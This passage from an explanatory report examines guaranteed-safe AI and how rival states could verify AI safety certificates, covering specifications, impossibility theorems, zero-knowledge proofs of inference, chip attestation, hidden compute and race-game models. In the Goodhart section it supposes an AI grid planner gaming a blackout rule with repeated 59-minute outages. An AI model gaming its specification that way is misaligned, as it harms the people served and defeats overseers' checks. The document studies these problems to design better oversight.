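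This is a clever way to replace a theory of psychology with a count of possible messages. But a thousand one-bit answers could together carry a message of about 125 characters. Most practical problems also have many acceptable solutions, and the choice among them can carry a message. The specification could ask for the cheapest safe plan and include a rule for breaking ties, but proving that a plan is the cheapest may be much harder than proving that it is safe. The method cannot help with an assistant built only for conversation.

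### Does every safety method have this problem?

Dalrymple and colleagues respond that the objection about complexity applies to every safety method. Any method relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit. If nobody can model the world well enough to show that a system meets a specification, they argue, then presumably nobody can ensure that it does.

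Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI are right that testing also relies on assumptions, but those assumptions are different and sometimes weaker. A driverless car tested on a real road meets real pedestrians, and nobody has to describe them first. The tester assumes that future pedestrians will be similar, whereas the author of a proof has to assume that the model includes everything pedestrians might do. For a system that doesn't recognise tests and works in stable conditions, the tester's assumption could easily be the safer one.

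Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI also argue that an AI can be seriously dangerous only if it can make complicated plans that work reliably, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while a proof has to cover every plan the system might choose. The AI's knowledge of the world may also be spread across billions of weights, in a form that no negotiator could inspect.

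### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Other objections come from mathematics. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. This also rules out many safety checks, such as a procedure that could always tell whether a program will ever send the command "open valve". If that procedure existed, someone could take any program, block its own commands and add "open valve" at the end. The new program would send the command if and only if the original stopped, so the procedure would solve Turing's problem. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack.

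Rice's theorem rules out a single verification procedure that works for all programs. Omohundro replies that GS AI doesn't need one, because developers can design programs to be easy to verify and a gatekeeper can reject the rest. The seL4 team has already proved a great deal about one carefully designed program. The theorem does not apply to a neural network of fixed size whose inputs have a maximum length, because a verifier could in principle try every input, although the time this would take is an obstacle.

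Omohundro errs in the other direction, arguing that if a system is safe, Gödel's completeness theorem ensures that a proof of this exists. The theorem applies to statements that hold in every situation the axioms allow, and a real machine is only one of those situations. Suppose the axioms state that the probability of the fault counter rising is at most 0.3, and the true value is 0.2. The machine meets its limit of one in 10,000, but nobody can prove this from the axioms, because they also allow a machine with a probability of 0.3, which would break the limit. The developer needs a stronger axiom, and only measurements or a theory of the machine can justify one. Even when a proof exists, the theorem does not limit how long it might be.

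*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that, under strict definitions of the three terms, an AI system cannot be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people accept that it is safe. It is generally intelligent if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

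In the simplest version of their proof, Panigrahy and Sharan build a program that queries the AI system about whether the program itself always stops. If the system answers yes, the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops at once. A safe system can't answer yes, because that would make the answer false. The program therefore stops, and anyone who accepts that the system is safe can prove this in a few lines, so people can solve a problem that the system cannot. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for finding routes through networks, and for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of certain answers.

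The theorem is correct, but it does little to weaken the case for GS AI. A gatekeeper can answer "don't know" about a program built to contradict it and still run a power grid safely. Another AI system could also verify the program. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions of safety and trust may work well in practice. Their result does rule out a single trusted system that could settle every question people can settle.

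Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, summarises a result about whether an AI can check that it has understood its instructions. In Young's simplified version, each ambiguous term has two possible meanings, and the AI must find a combination that satisfies all the constraints. Thirty terms allow about a billion combinations. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Young concludes that any system that makes such judgements quickly must be relying on rules of thumb.

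However, once someone finds a combination that works, anyone can check it quickly, as certification requires. Negotiators can also avoid much of the problem by giving each term a single meaning.

Young also concludes that a specification of harm is always incomplete. The paper measures, in bits, how much a specification reveals about whether something is really harmful. If half of all cases are harmful, there is one bit to learn about each case. A specification that is right 95% of the time, with errors equally likely in either direction, provides about 0.71 bits. Young's proof that a specification always falls short of the full amount assumes that harm is an ambiguous concept outside the specification, which no written rule can fully settle. This assumption is plausible, but it already contains most of the conclusion.

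More importantly, the number of bits does not measure safety. A rule that forbids every action provides no information about which actions are harmful, yet it allows no harmful action. Young's result rules out a perfect definition of harm, but a cautious specification does not need one, because it can forbid the doubtful cases along with the harmful ones. Young similarly recommends physical limits on a machine's speed, force and reach that work whatever its software does. These would suit a robot better than a system that influences the world through words.

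### When a rule becomes a target

Even a cautious specification can fail if an AI system searches hard for ways around it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that "harm" is vague, because people disagree about borderline cases, so specification writers often replace it with something they can measure. That measure may track harm well in normal conditions but stop doing so once a system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

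A specification for a power grid might limit the number of blackouts that last more than an hour. With human operators, a low number would suggest that the grid was reliable. An AI planner told to cut costs could black out one district after another for 59 minutes and prove that it had kept the rule. The instruction to cut costs pushes it towards plans that only just comply.

Omohundro suggests starting with the rules engineers already use, such as those for bridges, and having a proof checker confirm that each design follows them. But these rules work partly because the people who apply them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could look for a weakness that the rules don't cover. Omohundro agrees that current engineering practice probably won't withstand powerful AI adversaries, and wants proofs that cover every attack available to a given class of adversaries, though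 someone still has to define that class.

A specification is harder to exploit if it covers the whole system rather than one component. Defining when a car's camera software has correctly recognised a pedestrian is very difficult, but defining a collision is much easier. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends searching specifications for loopholes, by hand or with automated attacks. Dalrymple also expects AI to find cases where two proposed specifications give different results, so that people can decide which result they want. Ammann argues that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and that people most need to audit these.

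### Whose harms count?

Writing a specification also involves political choices that mathematics cannot settle. Suppose a power grid crosses the border between State A and State B. If the specification limits the total number of households without power, the AI can meet it by protecting State A's cities and cutting off State B's villages. A separate limit for each country would prevent this but might cause more blackouts overall. A limit on deaths would leave out lost income.

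Negotiators could fight over the world model as well. If the fault counter's probability of a rise is 0.2, it passes with a limit of one in 10,000. A government that wants it to fail could ask for a limit of one in 20,000, or keep the limit and insist that the model allow probabilities up to 0.3. Either demand would make the counter fail, though the second sounds like a technical point about uncertainty.

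Dalrymple and colleagues see explicit assumptions as an advantage because regulators and the public can challenge them. That is true within a country whose regulator can eventually decide. Between rival countries, explicit assumptions also help a government that wants to delay, since that government can always name another hazard the model should include.

### Deliberation and bargaining

In 2024, ARIA offered £3.4 million for research on these questions. It asked for tools to help representative groups discuss acceptable risks, and for methods of bargaining when their differences are irreconcilable. Its programme page lists six funded teams, working on subjects such as combining people's safety preferences, writing specifications through public deliberation, and AI that follows the law.

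The call suggests that groups could agree on a "societal risk curve", which sets the highest acceptable frequency for accidents of each size. The nuclear and aviation industries already use such curves. A group might accept an accident that kills ten or more people once in a thousand years, and one that kills a thousand or more once in 100,000 years. Each point on the curve could become a limit in a specification. To draw the curve, people must decide how much worse they consider one large disaster than many small ones.

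Markus Brill, who leads one of the teams, co-wrote *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people can decide together which options are acceptable. It gives three reasons to reject an option: too few people accept it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists. To protect minorities, it lets a group block an option if all the group's members find that option unacceptable and agree that enough of the other options are better. The larger the group, the fewer such options it needs.

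With two voters and ten options, each voter can block an unacceptable option if they prefer at least six others. If the two rank the options in opposite order and each dislikes their bottom four, only the middle two survive. This is an attractive way to find a compromise, but the voters in the study are individuals in one society. A state can refuse to sign a treaty even if it dislikes only one of the surviving options.

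A method that requires everyone's agreement therefore fits treaties better. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) describes a way to find a choice that meets every party's minimum standard, or to show that none exists. The parties only have to accept or reject each proposal, and the choice can be a mixture of options. Suppose a fast AI system completes every task with a risk of ten in a million, and a careful one completes 60% of tasks with a risk of one in a million. State A insists on completing 75% of tasks, and State B insists on a risk of at most five in a million. Neither system satisfies both states. If the fast system handles 40% of the work and the careful one handles the rest, together they complete 76% of tasks with an average risk of 4.6 in a million, which both states can accept.

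States may lie about their minimum standards to get a better deal. Unless decisions must be unanimous, they would also have to agree on how to count votes. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that weighting by population, equal weighting and protecting whoever is worst off reflect different values. India would have thousands of times as much influence as Iceland under population weighting, but the same influence under equal weighting. The paper recommends that researchers report who defines a safety constraint and whether it suppresses some populations more than others.

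In its 2024 call, ARIA described its tools as the eventual platform for a "global assurance mechanism", with which many parties could verify that AI systems follow internationally agreed norms. By May 2026, Ammann judged that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, and the programme turned to making society more resilient instead. Research on bargaining continues but has not yet produced a specification that two rival governments have accepted.

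### Agreeing on what is easy to prove

Negotiators under pressure to reach an agreement may choose a specification because their engineers can prove that a system meets it. The easiest properties to prove tend to be those that depend least on the outside world, such as "this program never sends that command". They are also the easiest for rivals to agree on, since there is no world model to argue about. But proving them shows the least about whether a system will cause harm. A government could then announce that it runs only "certified safe" AI when the certificate covers little more than a minor component, such as the login screen.

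Arms control has had a similar problem. The SALT I agreement of 1972 limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the warheads on each missile. The United States and the Soviet Union stayed within the launcher limits and kept adding warheads.

Easy properties can still be worth certifying. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend several for the near term, including AI hardware that works only in a permitted place or for a limited time. Such limits could be very useful in a treaty that names the exact property and does not call the system safe. Before signing, each side could try to describe a disaster that the specification would allow. If State B's experts can find one in an afternoon, a powerful AI system could probably find it too.

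## How could one state check another state's certificate?

Two states that agree on a specification still need a way to exchange and check certificates. ARIA originally hoped that its tools would become the platform for this, the "global assurance mechanism". Dalrymple therefore wanted anyone to be free to use and copy the modelling language, the proof language and the checker. He would allow patents only if their owners pledged not to use them aggressively. Among his reasons were that people would adopt open tools faster and that a patchwork of private rights would make it harder for countries to check each other's certificates. Open code also lets a suspicious government's engineers inspect the checker for backdoors.

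### One exchange in seven steps

Suppose a power grid crosses the border between State A and State B, and State A wants a neural network to control its side. The two states agree on the limit from the earlier grid example, a one-in-a-million chance of a blackout within the hour, and apply it to blackouts in either country.

| Step | What it establishes | What State B has to trust | What State A may have to reveal |
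|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree on the specification, world model and checker | Both states mean the same thing by "safe" | The experts who audited the world model | How its grid works |
| 2. State A produces a certificate | Nothing until someone checks it | Nobody | Nothing |
| 3. State B checks the certificate | The described controller meets the specification within the world model | Its own checker and computers | The certificate and, in the simplest version, the controller's weights |
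| 4. Tie the certificate to exact weights and code | The certificate is about one particular controller | Standard cryptography | A fingerprint of the controller's files |
| 5. Tie the weights and code to the hardware in use | That controller is running the grid | A proof system, a chip maker or its own inspectors | Commands and sensor readings, or access to the control centre |
| 6. Watch for departures from the world model | Whether there are signs that the model is wrong | The sensors | Live data about the grid |
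| 7. Renew or revoke the certificate | Whether the certificate is still valid | State A's reports of changes | Changes to the grid or the controller |

In this example the first step may be the most sensitive, because a model detailed enough to limit the risk of a blackout would also help a saboteur decide which lines to cut.

Once the states agree, they can exchange fingerprints of the files. A fingerprint is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. State B will therefore notice if State A later produces a slightly different world model. A fingerprint can also serve as a "cryptographic commitment". State A publishes the string now and keeps the file secret. If it later reveals the file, everyone can confirm that it is the original. State A adds secret random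 data to the file before calculating the fingerprint, so that State B cannot guess the contents and check its guesses against the string.

The second step needs no trust because State B judges only the finished certificate. State A can therefore keep its methods for finding proofs secret. In the third step, State B runs the checker, or several independent ones, as mathematicians did in November 2026 with Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

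A proof about a neural network is usually a proof about particular weights, so an ordinary checker needs access to them. State A might be willing to give State B the weights of a grid controller that has only a few thousand, but it would be very unlikely to do this with a frontier model. It could instead run the agreed checker on its own computers and send State B a zero-knowledge proof that the checker accepted the certificate. Or the two states could run the checker together in a data centre that neither controls.

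### Which system is the proof about?

By the fourth step, State B knows that some controller is safe within the model, but not yet that this is the controller on the grid. Ammann calls this a problem of "portability". When an organisation passes a proof to others who will act on it, such as a regulator, they need good reason to believe that it concerns this system and not another. Ammann lists zero-knowledge proofs, confidential computing and supply-chain security as relevant, but says they need more work before they suit the problem.

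State A could cheat most simply by certifying a cautious controller and installing a faster one. State B can catch this by comparing fingerprints, if it can find out which files are in use. But State A could also leave the certified network in place and add a small program that feeds it false readings or alters its commands before they reach the switches. The fingerprint and the proof therefore have to cover everything between the sensors and the switches. For a chatbot, this would include any hidden instructions and the rule for choosing each word. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a commitment that covers both of these, along with the weights and the number formats.

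Number formats matter because they affect how a chip rounds its results. Rounding also depends on the software, the order of the additions and how many requests the chip is handling at once. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that if one word of a language model's output changes, every word after it can change too. Sable, a system for proving what a language model computed, therefore converts the model into a version that uses only whole numbers, with an exact rule for every rounding. A safety certificate could refer to the same whole-number version. That would also remove the gap between the exact arithmetic that many neural network verifiers assume and the rounded arithmetic that chips perform.

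The conversion makes the model somewhat worse. One test used Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. The whole-number version's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) matched the original's 86.3% of the time. On a general knowledge test, two newer Qwen models lost at most 1.6 percentage points. State A would have to use the whole-number version, because the proofs would not cover the original.

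### Proving which model gave an answer

A zero-knowledge proof is one way to take the fifth step, because it can show that the model with a given fingerprint produced a given output. Such proofs depend on the fact that checking a calculation at one random point takes far less work than repeating it. Suppose State A claims that

(x + 3)(x + 5) = x² + 9x + 15

State B can try a random value for x, such as 10. The left side is 195 and the right side is 205, so the claim is false. The two sides agree only when x is 0. If State B picks x at random from two billion values, a false claim like this one has a one in two billion chance of passing.

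To prove an output, State A first publishes a commitment to the weights. It then writes the whole calculation as equations of this kind, though with far more variables, and shows that they hold at random points. A program derives the points from a fingerprint of everything State A has already sent, so State A cannot choose points that hide an error. In a zero-knowledge version, State A also mixes in random numbers that hide the weights but don't affect whether the equations hold. To check the output, State B needs only the commitment, the input, the output and the proof. Solberg estimates that each attempt to pass off a false proof in Sable would have roughly a one in 10^31 chance of success.

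These proofs used to take far too long. *DiFR* (2025) cites a 2024 system, zkLLM, that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A model makes a pass for each token it writes, so proving a 2,000-token reply this way would take more than 18 days. Solberg reports that Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM per parameter and token.

In November 2026 Anthropic announced FlashProve, which handles a much larger model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help to verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. The company also released the software as open source, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Solberg and Song give these figures for the two systems:

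| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, with about 32 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion |
| Proving time | 41–50 times as long as computing the same tokens | 71–93 times as long as a fast eight-chip system needs to read the prompt |
| Size of a proof | 106–477 MiB | About 18.8 MB |
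| Longest text | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| What a proof covers | The whole reply | One token by default; every token, by a looser test, as an option |
| Does it hide the weights? | No | Yes |

The two proving times use different baselines, so they do not show which system is faster. Sable takes 92.5 seconds and about 6.4 cents to prove 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B on a single chip. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor. For a treaty, FlashProve's secrecy probably matters more than Sable's ability to handle longer texts. Each Sable proof leaks a little information, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. FlashProve's commitment also has a limited life, but it can last for up to 688,127 batches of proofs.

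Lean has checked the mathematics behind FlashProve, but Anthropic has only tested the programs that implement it. State B would be wise to write its own program for checking the proofs.

The proofs from either system show which model gave a reply, but not whether the reply is harmful. They become useful to State B when combined with a safety certificate, which shows that the controller with a certain fingerprint meets the specification. The zero-knowledge proof then shows that a particular command came from that controller. Proving a small grid controller's commands should take far less computation than proving a language model's replies. But a proof that arrives a minute after the command cannot prevent a blackout unless the switches are set to wait for it.

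### Checking a sample

State A could spend less time computing proofs by proving only some of its replies. It would publish commitments to all of them, and State B would then choose which ones State A had to prove. If proving a reply takes 50 times as long as running the model, proving one in a hundred adds about half to the total computing time. If State A secretly uses another model for 5% of its replies, State B has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one by checking 100 at random. But if State A cheats on only one reply and State B checks one in a hundred, State A has a 99% chance of going undetected.

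A verifier can also sample the computation behind a single reply. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the prover commits to everything the network calculated, then opens one randomly chosen path through the network. For a model with seven billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with zkLLM. However, opening a path reveals the activations and weights along it, so State A would give away a little of its model with every check.

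Song's FlashProve-Next keeps the weights secret and works with models as companies run them, in rounded arithmetic. Song objects that systems such as FlashProve instead prove the calculations of a substitute model that uses whole numbers. On a long text, the substitute may choose a different word from the real model, and then an honest company can't produce a proof. This failure can also leak information, because whether it happens depends on the model's hidden calculations.

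To allow for rounding, FlashProve-Next checks random blocks of the calculation and accepts small differences. At its default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the words, and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch companies that save money by using a cheaper model, which would cause errors in nearly every block. Lowering the threshold for detection from a half to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the amount of checking by a factor of 6.6. The system is also at an early stage. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, and Song has not yet shown that this version keeps every secret.

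Sampling suits a customer who wants to know whether a company routinely cheats. State B is more worried about a rare command that causes a disaster, so it would need full proofs of every important command.

Another difference is that a FlashProve proof does not have to hide the question or the answer, because the customer already knows both. State B would not be State A's customer. State A might let State B see the grid's commands, but would not show it what an intelligence agency asks its models.

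### Trusting the chips instead

Attestation performs the fifth step with much less computation. The chip's maker puts a secret key in the chip. When a program starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the code and weights and signs it with the key. State B checks the signature against the maker's public records. Confidential computing adds encryption, so even the computer's owner cannot read the data while the program runs. Some leading AI chips already support both.

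With attestation, State B has to trust the chip maker. Song lists possible failures in the maker's master keys and the chip's built-in software, as well as side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or power use. State A's government could order a chip maker in its own country to sign a false fingerprint. If the maker is in State B, State A might suspect that the chips leak its data. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang similarly object that only a handful of companies make such chips and that an international system cannot depend on trust in any one of them. They estimate that new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

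*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues published at Oxford in 2025, points out that nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Instead of relying on the AI chips, the states could install simpler devices in the network cables between them, and these devices would make commitments to all the data that passes. The devices do not need the most advanced manufacturing, so the states could build them together in an older factory. The report suggests that a focused effort might need only several months to design, build and install them, but says that the cost and difficulty at a large scale are still unclear.

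Whether the commitments come from AI chips or from network devices, the rest of the Oxford scheme is the same:

1. State A's computers produce commitments to the code, weights and data that they use.
2. State A sends the same data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both states have built and inspected.
3. The neutral data centre confirms that the data match the commitments.
4. It runs agreed tests on the data, to which State B can add secret tests of its own.
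5. Only the results leave the building.

The fourth step in the report is meant for evaluations, but it could equally be a proof checker. State B would then learn whether the checker had accepted the certificate for the model in use, without seeing the model, the questions people ask it, or the certificate.

This arrangement requires both states to trust the building. Harack and colleagues assume that inspectors from both sides have examined all the hardware and monitor it continuously, and they call for much more research on resisting extremely sophisticated cyberattacks. The building would be a very attractive target because it would handle both states' most valuable models.

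Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this risk but need far more computing. The states could, for example, use confidential computing for everyday use and zero-knowledge proofs for the few commands that matter most. A cheat would then have to defeat both methods to falsify those commands. Harack and colleagues similarly suggest running their chip-based and network-based methods side by side, because they depend on trust in different things.

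### After the controller is switched on

For the sixth step, State B needs readings from the grid to check whether the world model still fits. State A owns most of the sensors and could send false readings, either deliberately to keep its certificate or because a sensor is faulty. Because two closely connected grids run at the same frequency, State B can compare some of State A's figures with its own meters. It couldn't do this for a system that operates entirely inside State A, so it would need its own sealed sensors there, or inspectors who compare State A's committed records with the equipment.

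State B also needs to know about changes that the monitor may miss. A new power station changes the world model, and further training changes the weights and therefore the fingerprint. Either change requires State A to get a new certificate. An expiry date makes this easier to enforce, since State B can refuse to renew a certificate until State A has reported all changes.

Revoking a certificate early is harder. The states could keep a shared list of valid fingerprints and remove the controller's fingerprint after an alarm. If the switches accept commands only from a system on the list, the backup controller would then take over. But State B could raise false alarms to disrupt its rival's grid, so the agreement would have to define what counts as an alarm and who can confirm it.

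Without such switches, State B also has to find out whether State A has turned the old controller off. A zero-knowledge proof or an attestation can show that a program ran, but not that a program isn't running on some other computer.

### Which rules states could verify

Harack and colleagues considered several kinds of agreement and judged whether states could verify each one, both now and after five years of serious effort:

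| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | Verifiable after five years' effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge about AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
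| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limitation in the first two rows is that the state sharing something must accept the risk that the other state will misuse it.

A rule that data centres may run only certified systems would belong in the fifth row. States could not verify compliance with it today, but they probably could after a few years of work. This finding concerns only verifying compliance, and doesn't mean that anyone will be able to prove a general-purpose system safe by then.

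To make their conclusions robust, Harack and colleagues assumed conditions that would make verification difficult. They assumed that developers could spread the training of a large model over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms would quickly let people do more with the same number of chips. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for their most secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work in detail.

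These assumptions make the "yes" in the fifth row more convincing than a prediction based on present conditions, but it still depends on generous assumptions about politics. The states have to build a neutral data centre together, let rivals inspect their hardware and pay for years of development. Without the will to do this, according to the report, most AI computing will remain unverifiable. Weapons do worse in the table because they move and governments want to keep the details secret. A certified grid controller is easier to check because the grid's location is public knowledge.

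### Systems that nobody declared

Even if all seven steps work, State A could have another system that it hasn't declared. State B's evidence covers only the controller that State A declared. Song notes that a FlashProve-Next proof shows only that a company has a valid record of a computation, whichever chip produced it. State A could therefore produce valid records for its declared models while its other chips ran something else.

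State B therefore also has to account for State A's computing resources. Harack and colleagues recommend concentrating on chips because they are physical objects and so easier to control than data or algorithms. Suppose State A declares 100,000 AI chips, which can do three million chip-days of work in 30 days. If verified records cover 2.7 million, the remaining 300,000 are enough to run 10,000 chips on something unknown for the whole month. State A would have to explain the difference, which might only be idle time and repairs.

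Much of the work on declared chips would be training, so State B would also need to know what training runs took place. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to find out without seeing the model. Before training, the developer publishes commitments to the data, the starting weights and the model's design. During training, it publishes commitments to its intermediate results, while the auditor's own device records fingerprints of the traffic between groups of chips. Without this device, the developer could invent a consistent record of a training run that never happened. The auditor then picks training steps at random, and the developer repeats each one and gives a zero-knowledge proof that the result matches the commitments and the traffic.

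The researchers estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of a training run of about $100 million, not counting the cost of making the proofs. Most of the added cost comes from making the chips give exactly the same results each time. By an earlier estimate, proving the entire run would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. The new estimate is much lower mainly because the method proves only a sample of the steps. The researchers expect a working prototype to take about 36 months, but they haven't built the system, and they list thirteen unsolved problems. Their design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their parameters for each token, both of which are now common at the frontier.

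Existing systems can prove small parts of training-related work. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for a sample of 512 tokens, for models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Just committing to the weights of the largest model would take about half an hour. A frontier training run involves millions of steps and a far larger model, so sampling seems unavoidable.

None of this helps with chips that State A has hidden. Harack and colleagues suggest that states look for them with satellite images and intelligence operations, and keep better track of AI chips and the machines that make them. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much power. But if developers can spread training over many small sites, as the Oxford report assumes, State B has to look for those too. It also has to decide what to do about gaming graphics cards, the best of which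 are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Excluding them would make the agreement much easier to carry out but leave a lot of AI work unregulated.

Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with undeclared sites. They keep accounts of nuclear material, visit declared sites and, since the Additional Protocol of 1997, take environmental samples that can reveal undeclared activity. AI is harder to inspect in one respect, because a model's weights, unlike uranium, can be copied onto a few disks by a thief or a government. Running the copy for many users still takes a lot of chips, so State B would count chips instead of models. State B would probably never find a small uncertified model, because it would need very few chips.

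## Could certified systems compete with uncertified frontier systems?

A state has little reason to hide an uncertified system unless it is better than the state's declared, certified systems. The size of that advantage therefore affects how hard State B has to look for hidden systems, and whether either state signs a treaty at all. ARIA built a small mathematical model of this question when it planned Safeguarded AI, then changed the programme when frontier AI improved faster than ARIA had expected.

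### ARIA's two-player model

An appendix to Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (ARIA, 2024) describes a game in which two players each choose between a safe design and mainstream AI. A player who chooses safe design uses superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Scores range from 0 to 1. Both players score 0 if there is a catastrophic accident, and a player who wins the race with mainstream AI and avoids an accident scores 1.

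Safe design gives up some of the value of mainstream AI, but only for a period of T years. Dalrymple assumes that the players spend this period making the world safe enough for powerful AI, partly by building defences against rogue systems, and can then use AI freely. During the period, safe design keeps a share a0 of the value. Value that arrives later counts for less, so the model multiplies it by a discount factor g for each year of waiting. The share that safe design keeps overall is

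a = g^T + a0(1 − g^T)

g^T is the share of all future value that arrives after the period ends. ARIA sets T at ten years and g at 1/1.0533, based on the US central bank's interest rate at the time. About 59.5% of the value then arrives after year ten, and a safe player gets all of it. A safe player also gets a fraction a0 of the 40.5% that arrives earlier. ARIA sets a0 at 16.9%, which adds about 6.8% of the total and brings a to 66%.

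The remaining numbers are harsher. Mainstream AI has a 50% chance of causing an accident, compared with 0.6% for safe design. A player who loses the race to mainstream AI keeps only 10% of what the winner gets. Safe design wins just 5% of races against mainstream AI, but a winner with a safe design shares the benefits almost equally. These are the resulting payoffs to one player:

| This player's choice | The other player chooses safe design | The other player chooses mainstream AI |
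|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

For example, if both choose mainstream AI, each has an even chance of scoring 1 or 0.1, which averages 0.55. The accident risk halves this to about 0.28.

Each player does best by making the same choice it expects from the other. For example, a player who expects the other to choose safe design gets a payoff of 0.66 by also choosing it and 0.51 by choosing mainstream AI. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. With these payoffs, a player should choose safe design if it thinks the other is at least 57% likely to do the same. A treaty with good verification could provide that confidence.

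The 16.9% is what ARIA hoped a successful programme would achieve, and nobody has measured it. Changing a0 while keeping ARIA's other numbers gives these results:

| Share of value kept during the period (a0) | Longest period for which cooperation is stable | Confidence in the other player needed for a ten-year period |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13 years | 70% |
| 5% | 14 years | 66% |
| 16.9% | 17 years | 57% |
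| 50% | 87 years | 41% |

In this model, two states could cooperate for ten years even if their certified systems were worthless, because most of the value comes afterwards. Better certified systems mainly reduce how much trust the states need. Dalrymple's targets for making cooperation possible, more than 5% of the value and less than 15 years, are roughly consistent with the table.

The model is much more sensitive to whether the period ends at all. If the world never became safe enough for unrestricted AI, *a* would be only 0.169, and both players would prefer the race even with a 50% chance of catastrophe.

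### How the accident risk changes the game

ARIA chose its 50% accident risk, which it calls "minimally confident", for lack of a better estimate. Other values can produce a different game.

This example uses illustrative numbers, not ARIA's. Safe design keeps 66% of the value and has a 5% accident risk. It always loses a race against mainstream AI, and the loser gets half of what the winner gets. If both players choose safe design, each gets 0.95 × 0.66, or about 0.63.

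Suppose mainstream AI has a 20% accident risk. A player who chooses it alone wins the race and gets 0.80, leaving the other with 0.40. If both choose it, each has an even chance of getting 1 or 0.5 when there is no accident, so the payoff is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.60. The table repeats the calculation for two other risks:

| Accident risk of mainstream AI | Both safe | Mainstream against safe | Both mainstream | Safe against mainstream | Type of game |
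|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 | Stag hunt |
| 20% | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.45 | Deadlock |

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players would rather be safe together than race, but each does better by choosing mainstream AI whatever the other does. In the deadlock, both prefer racing to being safe together. With these numbers, the game is a stag hunt if the accident risk is above about 37% and a deadlock if it is below about 16%.

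Whether verification helps depends on the game. In a stag hunt, evidence that State B is complying is enough to make State A want to comply. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same evidence makes cheating more tempting, so State A must also expect to be caught if it cheats. Suppose State B can still join the race on equal terms if it catches State A cheating. State A's payoff from cheating is then 0.60 if it is caught and 0.80 if it isn't, so complying is better only if the chance of being caught is above about 87%. In a deadlock, even perfect detection would not keep State A in the treaty, because State A would be content to race openly.

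ARIA's scale also treats a catastrophe as no worse than losing AI's future value. Most people would consider human extinction far worse. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, measures catastrophe and victory against a world where nobody builds superintelligent AI. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a lone builder with a 10% accident risk has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. Above that risk, a mutual pause is stable. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad, that threshold falls to 1%. According to the post, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

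A lower discount rate has a similar effect. With ARIA's numbers, the game is a stag hunt only if mainstream AI has an accident risk above about 34%. Lowering the annual discount rate from 5.33% to 1% reduces that threshold to about 9%. A government that discounts the future less than an investor does could therefore sign a treaty that the investor would reject, even with the same systems and evidence.

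### Unequal rivals and different beliefs

ARIA's players are equally strong. Suppose instead that State A would win 80% of races in which both sides use mainstream AI. In the illustrative game with a 20% accident risk, State A would then get 0.72 from a race and State B 0.48. State B would still want the treaty, but State A would prefer to race. The LessWrong post similarly finds that a favourite may want to race when the accident risk is low, even if its rival does not.

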